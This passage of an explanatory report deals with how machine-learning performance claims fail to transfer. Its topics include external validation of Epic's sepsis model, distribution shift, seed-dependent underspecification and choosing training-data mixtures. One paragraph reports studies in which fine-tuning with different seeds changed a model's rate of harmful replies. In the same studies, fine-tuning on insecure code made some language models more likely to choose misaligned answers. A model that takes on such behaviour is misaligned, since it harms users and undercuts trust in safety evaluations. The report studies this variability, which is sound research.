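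In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital. An external validation is a test on data from outside the places where the developer built the model. The team looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

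Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 percent, while raising alerts for 18 percent of all hospital stays. About 12 percent of those alerts were correct, compared with nearly 7 percent if stays had been picked at random. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not already received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

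The figures of about 0.8 and 0.63 measure different things, so the difference between them doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost by moving to a new hospital. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of federal health agencies and excluded scores from after treatment had begun. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, in which the model looked accurate on predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when their doctors already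 suspected it.

Comparing sites under the same definition of sepsis gives a better estimate of how much the place matters. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 encounters at four American health systems and uses the Sepsis-3 definition throughout. All four systems were running both the 2018 model and its 2022 replacement. The old model had the same parameters at each site, yet its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Prevalence cannot explain this range, because AUC measures how often the model scores a patient with sepsis above one without it, however many there are of each. The patients themselves, or the way hospitals test and record them, must have differed. One likely reason is that the old model used antibiotic orders as an input, and hospitals differ in when they order antibiotics.

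The new model is a different kind of formula, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. Every hospital had done so, and the new model performed better than the old one on every measure at all four.

| New model, after local tuning | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
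| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the developer's figures held up. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan's was lower, by a small margin. But none of these hospitals could rely on a single average. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its alarm would have caught fewer than 60 percent of cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but, as in the worked example, a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

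Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that the model does better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on those that begin in hospital, which are harder to predict. Michigan and Oregon, where the model did worst, are referral centres with sicker patients. In an earlier comparison of nine hospitals, the old model also did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

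Two other evaluations ran the new model silently, so no clinician saw its scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained it on local data and tested it on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. That spread is about as wide as the one between the four health systems, so a hospital comparing two published figures has to check the definitions before drawing conclusions about the places. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC was between 0.88 and 0.90 at academic, community and small rural hospitals. It varied more between parts of the hospital. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, it was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

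Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version without local tuning at three other Massachusetts hospitals, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The model reached an AUC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score, about as good as the tuned versions elsewhere. This is fair evidence that the new model can still rank patients well at other hospitals. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, the average AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each correct one.

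### When the old score is a good guide

Early studies of image models also found large drops in accuracy. In 2021 Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets built around shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and new countries. In its best-known task, a model learns to find tumour tissue in slides from three hospitals and is then tested on slides from another. Standard training gave about 93 percent accuracy on the familiar hospitals and 70 percent on the new one, and the methods then available for handling such shifts did not reliably close the gap. Larger models pretrained on many more images have since passed 90 percent at the new hospital, so the original figures no longer reflect what image models can do.

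The best reply to these concerns is that scores from the original domain remain informative even when they are too high. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted the accuracy of many image models in the original domain against their accuracy in a new one. On satellite photographs, wildlife pictures and new versions of standard benchmarks, the points fell close to a straight line after the axes were rescaled. Models usually did worse in the new domain, but those that were better in the original domain were still better in the new one. This relationship held across different model designs, settings and amounts of training data, and was much tighter than the bound on target error would suggest.

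This pattern helps a buyer choose between two models. The sepsis results fit it, since Epic's new model beat the old one at all four sites, though two models are too few to establish a linear relationship. The pattern is less useful to a hospital that needs to know how many cases its alarm will miss, because the developer has to test some models on labelled data from the target setting to locate the line.

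Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoided the need for labels in *Agreement-on-the-Line* by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed nearly the same one, so a developer could estimate the line from unlabelled data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed another method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose a model is right on 90 percent of the old cases. The developer finds the confidence level that 90 percent of those cases exceed, then counts how many new cases exceed it. If 80 percent do, the estimated accuracy in the new domain is 80 percent. These estimates were considerably more accurate than those from earlier methods on a range of image and text datasets.

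Scores in the old and new domains do not always follow a line, however. Miller, Taori and colleagues found only a weak relation on some artificially corrupted images and on the tumour slides from *WILDS*, where the only change is the hospital. Models with similar scores on slides from the old hospitals did very differently on slides from the new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found sets of models for which a higher score in the old domain went with a lower score in the new one, on the same slides and on other datasets. They argued that earlier studies had missed such cases because of the models they chose to compare.

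Accuracy estimates from unlabelled data can be wrong because a model can be confident in its mistakes, and P(Y | X) can change without any visible change in the inputs. Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate accuracy from such data without some assumption about the shift.

Leest and colleagues measured how much a wrong assumption about how data has changed affects estimates of a model's performance. Their model predicts which customers will leave a music service. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers found with the share of warnings that were right. When customers really had become less active, reweighting the old data estimated the new score to within 0.01 on average, while assuming no change was off by 0.12. When they instead simulated a database fault that recorded active customers as inactive, reweighting was off by 0.16, worse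 than the 0.09 from assuming no change. A method that assumed a recording fault was off by 0.05 in that case, but by 0.41 when behaviour had changed. The data came from one service, but a hospital that records missing tests as zeros would face the same problem.

### Naming the domain

The reliable solution is to collect labelled cases where the system will be used, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital adopting the sepsis model do this. Small hospitals find this harder. Estimating a sensitivity of about 60 percent to within 5 points either way takes roughly 370 patients with sepsis. Michigan had 1,345 in four months. The two small rural hospitals in the Boston study had 102 between them in five and a half months, so they would need about 20 months to collect enough even if they pooled their patients. Such hospitals have to rely on evidence from similar places, and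 someone has to judge whether those places are similar enough. A developer with no cases from the place of use also has to choose the model's settings without them, a problem which a later section discusses.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that the domain is part of a performance claim, not a qualification added afterwards. That seems right, and the sepsis studies suggest how much detail a claim needs. "The model has an AUC of 0.82" is incomplete. The complete claim is that the model had an AUC of 0.82 under the Sepsis-3 definition, for adults at the University of Michigan's hospital between November 2024 and March 2025, after tuning on that hospital's records. It also has to state that the figure excludes the 30 percent of sepsis cases that met the definition within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available.

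## Models that pass the same test and behave differently in use

The image models in the last section scored similarly on tumour slides from the familiar hospitals but very differently on slides from a new one. A developer who had slides only from the familiar hospitals would have had no reason to prefer one model to another. Models can differ this way even when they come from the same data, code and settings, because training involves chance. The parameters usually start from random values, and the procedure takes the training cases in random order. A number called the seed determines both, so retraining with a different seed produces a different model.

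D'Amour and colleagues, a group of 40 researchers mostly at Google, named this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many distinct models with nearly the same held-out error. Those models may behave very differently in use, and the held-out test can't show which one the developer has. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those their training procedure enforces. Often the procedure enforces only accuracy on held-out data.

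In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described a related idea, the "Rashomon effect", named after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. A Rashomon set contains every model of a given type whose error is within a small margin of the best, including models that no training run would find, whereas underspecification concerns only the models that a particular training procedure returns. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of five credit and income datasets, changing only the seed. The networks performed about equally well, but the explanations for the same prediction often differed from one network to another, which matters to an applicant who wants to know why a bank refused a loan.

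### Why more of the same data does not help

D'Amour and colleagues introduce the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Each person is susceptible, infectious or recovered. Let β be the number of people that one infectious person infects per day when everyone else is susceptible, D the average number of days a person stays infectious, and I the number of infectious people. While nearly everybody is still susceptible,

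dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Early case counts therefore determine the difference β − 1/D, but neither β nor D by itself. Suppose the counts grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. If people stay infectious for 5 days, β has to be 0.3, and about 6 percent of the population will be infectious at the peak. If they stay infectious for 20 days, β has to be 0.15, and the peak is about 30 percent. Holding back some of the early counts as a test set doesn't help, because both curves fit all the early counts almost perfectly. A fitting program will return one of the many possible pairs of β and D, depending on where it starts.

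Moving to a new hospital can hurt every model alike or only some of them. Suppose the training hospital scanned its sickest patients on a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. If the mark predicts disease better than the tissue does, any model with a top held-out score will rely on the mark, and all such models will fail at a second hospital that doesn't have the machine. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural mismatch. Changing the seed won't help, because models will still score best by relying on the mark. But if the mark and the tissue predict disease equally well at the first hospital, some training runs may produce models that rely on the mark, while others produce models that rely on the tissue. Their held-out scores will be the same, but only the models that rely on the mark will fail at the second hospital.

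A developer can look for underspecification by training several models that differ only in the random seed and comparing them on a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to probe one required behaviour. If all the models do badly, the likely cause is the data or the task. If some do well and others badly, that behaviour depends on the seed, and the training procedure does not reliably produce it.

### How far apart the models were

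In their main image experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on the ImageNet benchmark. They also used versions of a larger model, BiT, that shared the same pretraining (early training on broad data) on 300 million other images. These versions differed only in how their fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) began and proceeded. The stress tests used deliberately degraded ImageNet pictures.

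| Average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between models in brackets | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures (held-out test) | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

Pixelation caused both kinds of failure. It lowered the ResNet-50 models' scores by 56 points on average, and no choice of seed would have recovered most of that loss. The spread between models was also about 24 times as wide as on ordinary pictures. If the scores roughly followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 models would be about 11 points apart on pixelated pictures, though a buyer comparing their held-out scores would have seen no difference. The models differed little on pictures with altered brightness.

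Some of the difference between models' test scores is only luck with the test cases. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) measured this by training a small image network 60,000 times on the CIFAR-10 benchmark. The standard deviation in accuracy between runs was 0.15 percentage points on the 10,000 test pictures, but only about 0.03 points in true accuracy over the whole distribution. Models that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test pictures were on average 0.02 points better than the rest on the other half. A developer who keeps retraining until the held-out score improves is therefore mostly selecting models that were lucky on the test cases.

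For yes-or-no tasks, Jordan derived a formula for this noise. If the true error hardly varies between seeds, then

variance of the test error ≈ average error / 2n

Even if all the models are equally good, their test scores will differ by chance. With an average error of 5 percent and 10,000 test cases, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.16 points. The spread on pixelated pictures is far too wide to be this kind of noise, because the test set has 50,000 pictures.

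Jordan's results are the best reply to the worry about underspecification. On data like the training data, the seed makes almost no difference to the error rate, so the held-out test reliably measures how a model will perform on such data. The reply is weaker when the data change. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary pictures and 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. Among 50 such networks, the best and worst would be expected to differ by more than a point on sketches. Many buyers could accept that difference, but whether a buyer should worry depends on the requirement, and the held-out score doesn't show which requirements the seed affects. The straight-line relation between accuracy in old and new domains doesn't show this either, since it describes models whose held-out scores differ.

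### Three kinds of stress test

The degraded pictures are an example of a shifted test, in which testers change the conditions and measure accuracy again. D'Amour and colleagues ran a more practical one on models that detect eye disease caused by diabetes, using photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Performance varied more between models trained from different seeds on the new camera than on the familiar ones. A shifted test can show whether a model still works after a particular change, but it needs labelled cases, and the result for one camera may not hold for another.

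Testers can also break the score down by subgroup without changing the data. D'Amour and colleagues did this by skin type for models that identify skin conditions. Overall accuracy was stable across random seeds, but accuracy within some skin types was not. Subgroup tests can reveal harm that doesn't show in the average, but accuracy in small groups varies widely by chance alone.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, checked whether differences between speech transcription models were due to the choice of test recordings. They compared how well the models transcribed speakers with different accents, at first using only 2,333 recordings, 51 of them from one group. When they expanded the set to 8,998 recordings, the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings shrank to a ninth of its original size. The spread between models with different random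 seeds hardly changed, so the models did differ.

The last kind of test uses matched pairs, in which testers change one detail of an input, keep the rest, and see whether the answer changes. D'Amour and colleagues used this method to check whether language models relied on associations between gender and occupation, and found that the seed affected how heavily the models relied on them. They also examined models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. These models can use physiological signals, such as a blood measurement, or operational ones, such as the time of day staff ordered a test. When the researchers altered the operational details in the records, models with similar held-out scores reacted differently. A model that has learned one hospital's routine may fail when the routine changes.

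Like the cropped scans in the first section, matched pairs need no labels, and they are the most direct way to find out what a model relies on. They can't show how many extra mistakes relying on a cue will cause in use, because that depends on how often the cue doesn't match the right answer.

### Whether large pretrained models have the same problem

Models have grown enormously since D'Amour and colleagues published their experiments in 2020, and pretraining on a vast range of text might make results depend less on chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) checked this by comparing ten pretraining runs, each with its own random seed, at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent between seeds. Only two of the fifty runs were outliers, and both had shown sudden jumps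 in error during training.

The individual answers were less consistent. Two models that differed only in the seed scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since small models guess a lot. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* that only larger models grew more alike again late in pretraining. Models agreed less about rare words than about common ones. Scale seems to help most where data are plentiful, but developers would most like to know what a model will do in unusual cases.

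In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) found a much wider spread on an artificial task. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the models had to infer the map from these statements. By the usual measure, the models' pretraining errors were all within 5 percent of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines that join cities. No question in the training examples mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere.

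On held-out questions of the same kind, the median model was right 89 percent of the time. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent, and only 15 models reached 30 percent. Pretraining error was little help in finding these 15, since only two of them were among the tenth of the models with the lowest error. The researchers also fine-tuned real language models from the PolyPythias family to answer questions that combine two separately learned facts. Accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 percent across ten seeds at 160 million parameters, and from 30 to 54 percent at 410 million.

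These models are tiny by current standards, and Yang and Park say that nobody knows whether the effect persists in much larger pretraining runs. Repeating such a run ten times to find out would be extremely expensive. Fine-tuning is cheaper to repeat, so it has provided evidence from bigger models. Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned a speech model with about 2 billion parameters on 460 hours of audiobooks, using six seeds. Every run started from the same parameters, which should have reduced the spread.

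Word error rates on held-out audiobooks differed by at most 0.04 points across seeds. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the seed with the best score on the audiobooks had the worst score on Common Voice. For a larger version with 8 billion parameters, trained with three seeds, the spread was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice. More varied training data reduced the effect but did not remove it.

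*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when a model was fine-tuned to reason in Greek, the random seed affected its accuracy more than any of the changes tried in the data or training recipe. It would take about 11 runs of each version to distinguish the largest improvement, 6.3 points, from chance. But across three seeds, the model always reasoned in Greek and at about the same length.

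Safety behaviour can also vary. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five copies of a language model with a billion parameters went through the same fine-tuning with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, a score for harmful replies was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Safety behaviour can also depend on when pretraining stops. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made models from some stages of pretraining more likely to choose misaligned answers and models from other stages slightly less likely.

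Together, these results suggest that the problem still occurs in large pretrained models, at least in fine-tuning. The models mostly get similar average scores on familiar data but differ in particular behaviours. It is an open question whether the problem also occurs in the pretraining of today's largest models.

### What the proposed remedies can do

The first remedy is to run more stress tests and use the results to choose among models. D'Amour and Heller recommend a stress-testing protocol for any system meant for real use. A developer could train 20 classifiers, discard those that do badly on the new camera, and check the best one on fresh photographs from that camera. If the spread in results is wide enough, this selects for a real difference, unlike picking the best held-out score. It requires 20 training runs, which is practical for a small classifier, but the maker of a large language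 model may have only one pretraining run to choose from. Spotting good runs early would help such developers, but the signs are unreliable. The best one that Yang and Park found, a quick measurement before fine-tuning, ranked only seven of the 15 good models in the top tenth.

Many researchers don't check how much their models vary with the random seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites a survey of 85 language processing papers, which found that more than half may have misused seeds and 24 used only a single fixed seed.

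A stress test can cover only behaviour that someone thought to require. The dermatology developers could compare skin types because they knew that skin type might matter and had estimates of it for their patients. In Yang and Park's experiment, a tester who didn't think to check lines between regions would have passed nearly all 278 models. Each new test can catch one kind of difference between models, but nobody has a complete list of the kinds. D'Amour and Heller accept this and expect developers to keep revising their tests, because requirements and the world keep changing.

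A developer can also train several models and average their answers instead of choosing one. This combination, called an ensemble, evens out random differences between training runs. Ley and colleagues found that two ensembles gave more similar explanations than two single models did, without any loss of accuracy. Ordinary ensembles needed impractically many networks to become consistent. The researchers got up to five times the improvement from the same number of trained networks by adding variants, made either by slightly changing a network's parameters or by following a path of equally good models between two networks.

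But an ensemble can be consistent and still behave badly, because it tends towards whatever the training procedure usually produces. If most runs rely on the mark left by the portable scanner, an average over many runs will probably rely on it too, and more consistently. In Yang and Park's experiment, 216 of the 278 models did little or no better than chance on questions that mixed regions, so there is no reason to expect averaging a random handful to help much. Ensembles are more useful for flagging uncertain cases. When the members disagree about a patient, the training data haven't determined the answer, and the system can pass the case to a doctor. This fails if all the members make the same mistake.

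Domain knowledge addresses the cause by ruling out some of the models that the data allow. In the epidemic example, doctors can observe patients to measure D, the time they stay infectious. The early case counts then determine β, and the range of possible peaks narrows sharply. D'Amour and Heller suggest building known causes and effects into a model, or training it on altered copies of the data. For example, a developer who knows that blur should not change a diagnosis can add blurred copies of the scans with the same labels. Jordan compared two changes that lowered accuracy equally, and leaving out altered copies produced 3.5 times as much variance between runs as removing data.

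Yang and Park tested the strongest possible version by giving their models the true coordinates of every city. Accuracy on questions that mixed regions rose from 17 to 90 percent. Developers rarely have such complete knowledge. There is no equivalent table for what makes tissue cancerous, and a developer's beliefs about the domain may be wrong. Yang and Park also tried shuffled coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but false position. These models also learned the fine-tuning task, so a held-out test would not have revealed that their map was wrong, but their accuracy on questions that mixed regions stayed at 17 percent.

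## Choosing the mix of training data for a domain

Yang and Park could give their models a true map, the one thing the models lacked. Developers usually have to teach a model about a domain less directly, through its training data. A language model learns from web pages, code, books and scientific papers, and a hospital's risk model may learn from the records of a dozen other hospitals. Someone has to decide how much of each source to include, and researchers call the resulting shares the data mixture.

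### The best mixture depends on the use

Suppose there are K sources, and let h_i be the share of the training data that comes from source i, so that the shares add up to 1. Let L_i(h) be the model's average loss on cases like those in source i after training on the mixture h, and let w_i be the share of such cases in use. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, state the problem as choosing h to minimise

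w₁L₁(h) + w₂L₂(h) + … + w_K L_K(h)

for a fixed model size and a fixed amount of training data. The weights w describe the domain of use. If developers split off their held-out cases at random from the training pool, the held-out test weights the losses by h instead.

Finding L_i(h) for one mixture takes a full training run. With ten sources and shares in steps of 5 percent, there are 10,015,005 mixtures (the number of ways to divide 20 equal portions among ten sources), too many to train a large model on each.

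A toy case with two sources shows what the answer depends on. Let h be the share of the first source, and let the losses be 1/h on the first kind of case and 1/(1 − h) on the second, so that each loss falls as its own source gets more of the data. If the first kind makes up a share w of use, the total is w/h + (1 − w)/(1 − h). Setting the slope to zero gives

h/(1 − h) = √( w/(1 − w) )

The best share of training data for the first kind of case is 50 percent when that kind makes up half of use, 67 percent when it makes up 80 percent, and 75 percent when it makes up 90 percent. The best mixture therefore depends on how the system is used. Use tends to change over time, and the best mixture changes with it. If a developer trains on an even split and then finds that 90 percent of cases are of the first kind, the loss is 2, when the best mixture would have given 1.6.

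Matching the training data to the proportions of use does not solve the problem either. If 90 percent of the training data were of the first kind, as in use, the loss would also be 2, because there would be too little data on the second kind. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (2026) shows mathematically that, for a type of regression, a model can learn more about the target distribution from cases in a shifted distribution than from the same number of target cases. This requires the shifted cases to vary more in the features that vary least in the target.

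### From rules of thumb to proxy runs

For years developers set mixtures by hand. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, list the usual rules: give every source the same share, give each a share in proportion to its size, or favour sources that look good, such as Wikipedia. Makers of multilingual models often use a compromise between equal and proportional shares. If p_i is a source's natural proportion, its training share is

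p_i^(1/T) / ( p₁^(1/T) + … + p_K^(1/T) )

where T, the temperature, is 1 for proportional shares and very large for nearly equal ones. Several well-known models used a T of 3.33. With two languages, one of which makes up 1 percent of the text, that setting raises the small language to about 20 percent. These rules cost nothing and work tolerably, but they contain no information about what the model is for.

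A proxy run is a small training run that developers use to predict the result of a large one. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used two proxy runs in *DoReMi*, an early and influential method. They first trained a reference model with 280 million parameters on the default mixture of the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources. They then trained a second model of the same size and, during training, kept raising the share of the sources on which its loss was furthest above the reference model's. They used the average shares over that second run as the mixture for a model with 8 billion parameters.

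General web text rose from 11 to 61 percent of the mixture. The large model's accuracy on question-answering and similar tasks rose by 6.5 percentage points, and it reached the old mixture's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps. The model got better at questions drawn from Wikipedia even though Wikipedia's share fell, so a source's share is a poor predictor of how well a model will learn its contents. The method needs no weights w and guards against the worst result on any source, a reasonable aim for a developer who doesn't know what people will use the model for.

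In *RegMix*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used many more proxy models, each much smaller. They trained 512 models with about a million parameters each on random mixtures of 17 sources, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its mixture. The formula can predict the loss for a million mixtures in seconds, so they used it to search for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. All 512 runs together needed about 2 percent of the computation used to train one model with a billion parameters. To see how much the mixture matters, they also trained 64 models of that larger size on different mixtures. Accuracy ranged from 18.9 to 33.5 percent on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, but hardly varied on a test of social common sense.

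Researchers call such formulas mixing laws. Dai and Zheng list two, of which the simpler is

L_i(h) ≈ c_i + k_i · exp( t_i1·h₁ + … + t_iK·h_K )

Here c_i is the part of the loss that no mixture removes, and a negative t_ij means that data from source j help with cases of kind i. The other law has the form E_i + 1/(C_i1·h₁^γ + … + C_iK·h_K^γ), where the exponents γ can differ from term to term. The toy case is the simplest version of this law, in which each source helps only with its own kind of case, but real sources overlap more. Mao and Du (2026) reanalysed the 512 proxy runs in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* and found that several sources that looked weak alone were useful in combination with web text.

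### A search step by step

The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the Olmo family of open language models, has described its procedure for choosing the mix in unusual detail. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) compared the options at each stage while preparing Olmo 3. They sorted web text into 24 topics and applied the procedure as follows.

1. Choose the tests that stand for use. They took 52 tasks in mathematics, programming and question answering and gave each the same weight.
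2. Draw random mixtures, centred on the natural proportions of the topics. The mixing law has 25 unknowns for each task, so 25 runs are the minimum. They recommend three times as many, or 75. In steps of 5 percent, 24 topics allow about 960 billion mixtures.
3. Train a proxy with 30 million parameters on each mixture and measure how well it predicts the right answers to each task.
4. Fit a separate mixing law for each task. A single law for the average score gave worse mixtures.
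5. Find the mixture with the best predicted average, with a penalty for straying from the natural proportions and a limit on repetition.
6. Train the large model on that mixture.

The billion-parameter models came out better with the penalty in step 5, even though at proxy size the search without it produced a better predicted score. The mixing law has errors, and a search for the best prediction tends to choose a mix whose predicted score is better than its real one, much as reusing a test set favours models that scored well by chance.

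The limit on repetition exists because good data run out. Suppose code makes up 5 percent of the available text, the developer plans to train on as many tokens (word fragments) as there are in the whole collection, and the search proposes 40 percent code. The model would then read every line of code eight times. Earlier work found that up to about four readings do little harm and that further ones help less and less. With N_j tokens available from source j, R tokens of training in total and at most k readings, the limit is

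h_j ≤ k·N_j / R

With k = 4, code can make up at most 20 percent of the mixture. If the developer doubles the length of training, that maximum falls to 10 percent, so a mixture that suits a short run may be impossible for a long one. The proxies can't reveal this problem because they train on so little text that they rarely repeat any. When Chen, Murray and colleagues loosened the limit, the share of software text rose steadily and that of literature fell, which suggests that some of the literature was only filler.

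Newer methods mostly aim to reduce the compute the search needs or to divide the data more finely. In simulations, Mao and Du used the classical theory of experiments to choose their proxy mixtures and needed about a quarter fewer runs. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) divided web text into 288 combinations of topic and format. With that many, the usual random sampling produced mixtures that nearly all resembled the natural one, so the proxies' scores barely differed. *LinMix* instead gave each combination either its maximum share or nothing. A simple formula fitted to those runs ranked the results of somewhat larger models with a correlation of at least 0.95, compared with at most 0.42 for random sampling.

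Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, trained a single proxy and adjusted each source's share of the data during training, raising it whenever that source's data lowered the loss on a validation set. This took 1.3 hours on one graphics processor, about 550 times less than the 512 proxies took. They warn that such a search can fit the quirks of the validation data.

That warning applies to every method here that optimises for chosen tests. The 52 tasks are a guess at what people will want from the model. More computing power only brings the mixture closer to the best one for that guess, so a developer who has the wrong w will get the wrong mixture, however good the search. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that the ranking of mixtures changed considerably from one validation set to another.

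### Whether small models can choose for large ones

All proxy methods assume that a mixture that ranks high for small models also ranks high for large ones. Good evidence supports this when the difference in model size is moderate. Liu and colleagues used the tiny models to predict the order of their 64 models with one billion parameters each, with a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. *Domain2Vec* found that the ranking of mixtures barely changed between 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters as long as the validation set stayed the same. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture found on a model with 8 billion parameters beat a hand-tuned one at 16 billion.

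Proxies can also be too small. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that proxies with at least 15 million parameters had rank correlations of about 0.9 with billion-parameter models, while proxies with one million reached only 0.73. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but the "one-million" models in their published code have closer to 15 million parameters. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) adds that tiny proxies become inaccurate for harder goals such as mathematics and programming, because they never train enough to make progress on them. A larger proxy isn't always better either. When Xie and colleagues used a proxy with a billion parameters, it gave more weight to a different collection of web text, and the final model was worse than with the 280-million-parameter proxy. They suspect their training method works less well at larger sizes.

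Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) make the best case against simply transferring a mixture from small models to larger ones, in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*. In a late stage of pretraining with five data sources, they found that the best mixture shifts steadily with model size, toward more general knowledge and less mathematics and code for larger models. They tested this on a model with 55 billion parameters, of which about 1.2 billion are active at a time.

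| How the mixture was chosen | Average score on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| By hand, as the best of many recipes tried on the large model | 0.496 |
| On small models, then copied | 0.514 |
| By a mixing law that includes model size | 0.532 |

Copying the small models' mixture captured half of the available gain. Two earlier laws fell in between, at 0.519 and 0.526. Differences that small could come from the random seed, but the overall pattern fits Dai and Zheng's explanation. In their account, sources share basic skills, such as grammar, and each also has rare skills of its own. A model of limited size learns the skills it meets most often and lacks the capacity for the rest, so sources compete for that capacity. A larger model can learn more, and its gain depends on how many rare skills remain to be learned from each source. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the improvement from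 a small model to a large one was 2.4 times the improvement from small to medium in mathematics, but 4.3 times in general knowledge.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Random mixtures include many bad ones, which are easy to rank, so even with a correlation of 0.97 across them, the best few could be somewhat out of order. Small models appear to be reliable for ruling out poor mixtures but only roughly right about the best one. Nobody outside the large companies can check how far this holds for today's largest models.

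Developers also have to repeat the search for a good mix, since they keep adding, splitting and cleaning sources until shortly before the final run. Chen, Murray and colleagues went through five such changes, ending with 64 sources. By keeping the old ratios among unaffected sources, they needed 74 percent fewer proxy runs than a full new search after each change would have taken, and still got 95 percent of the benefit.

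### When another hospital's data make a model worse

Makers of language models have more text than they can use from most sources, but a hospital that wants to predict which patients will die in intensive care has too few records of its own. The obvious remedy is to borrow records from other hospitals. In the formula, all the weight w is then on the first hospital, while most of the data come from the others.

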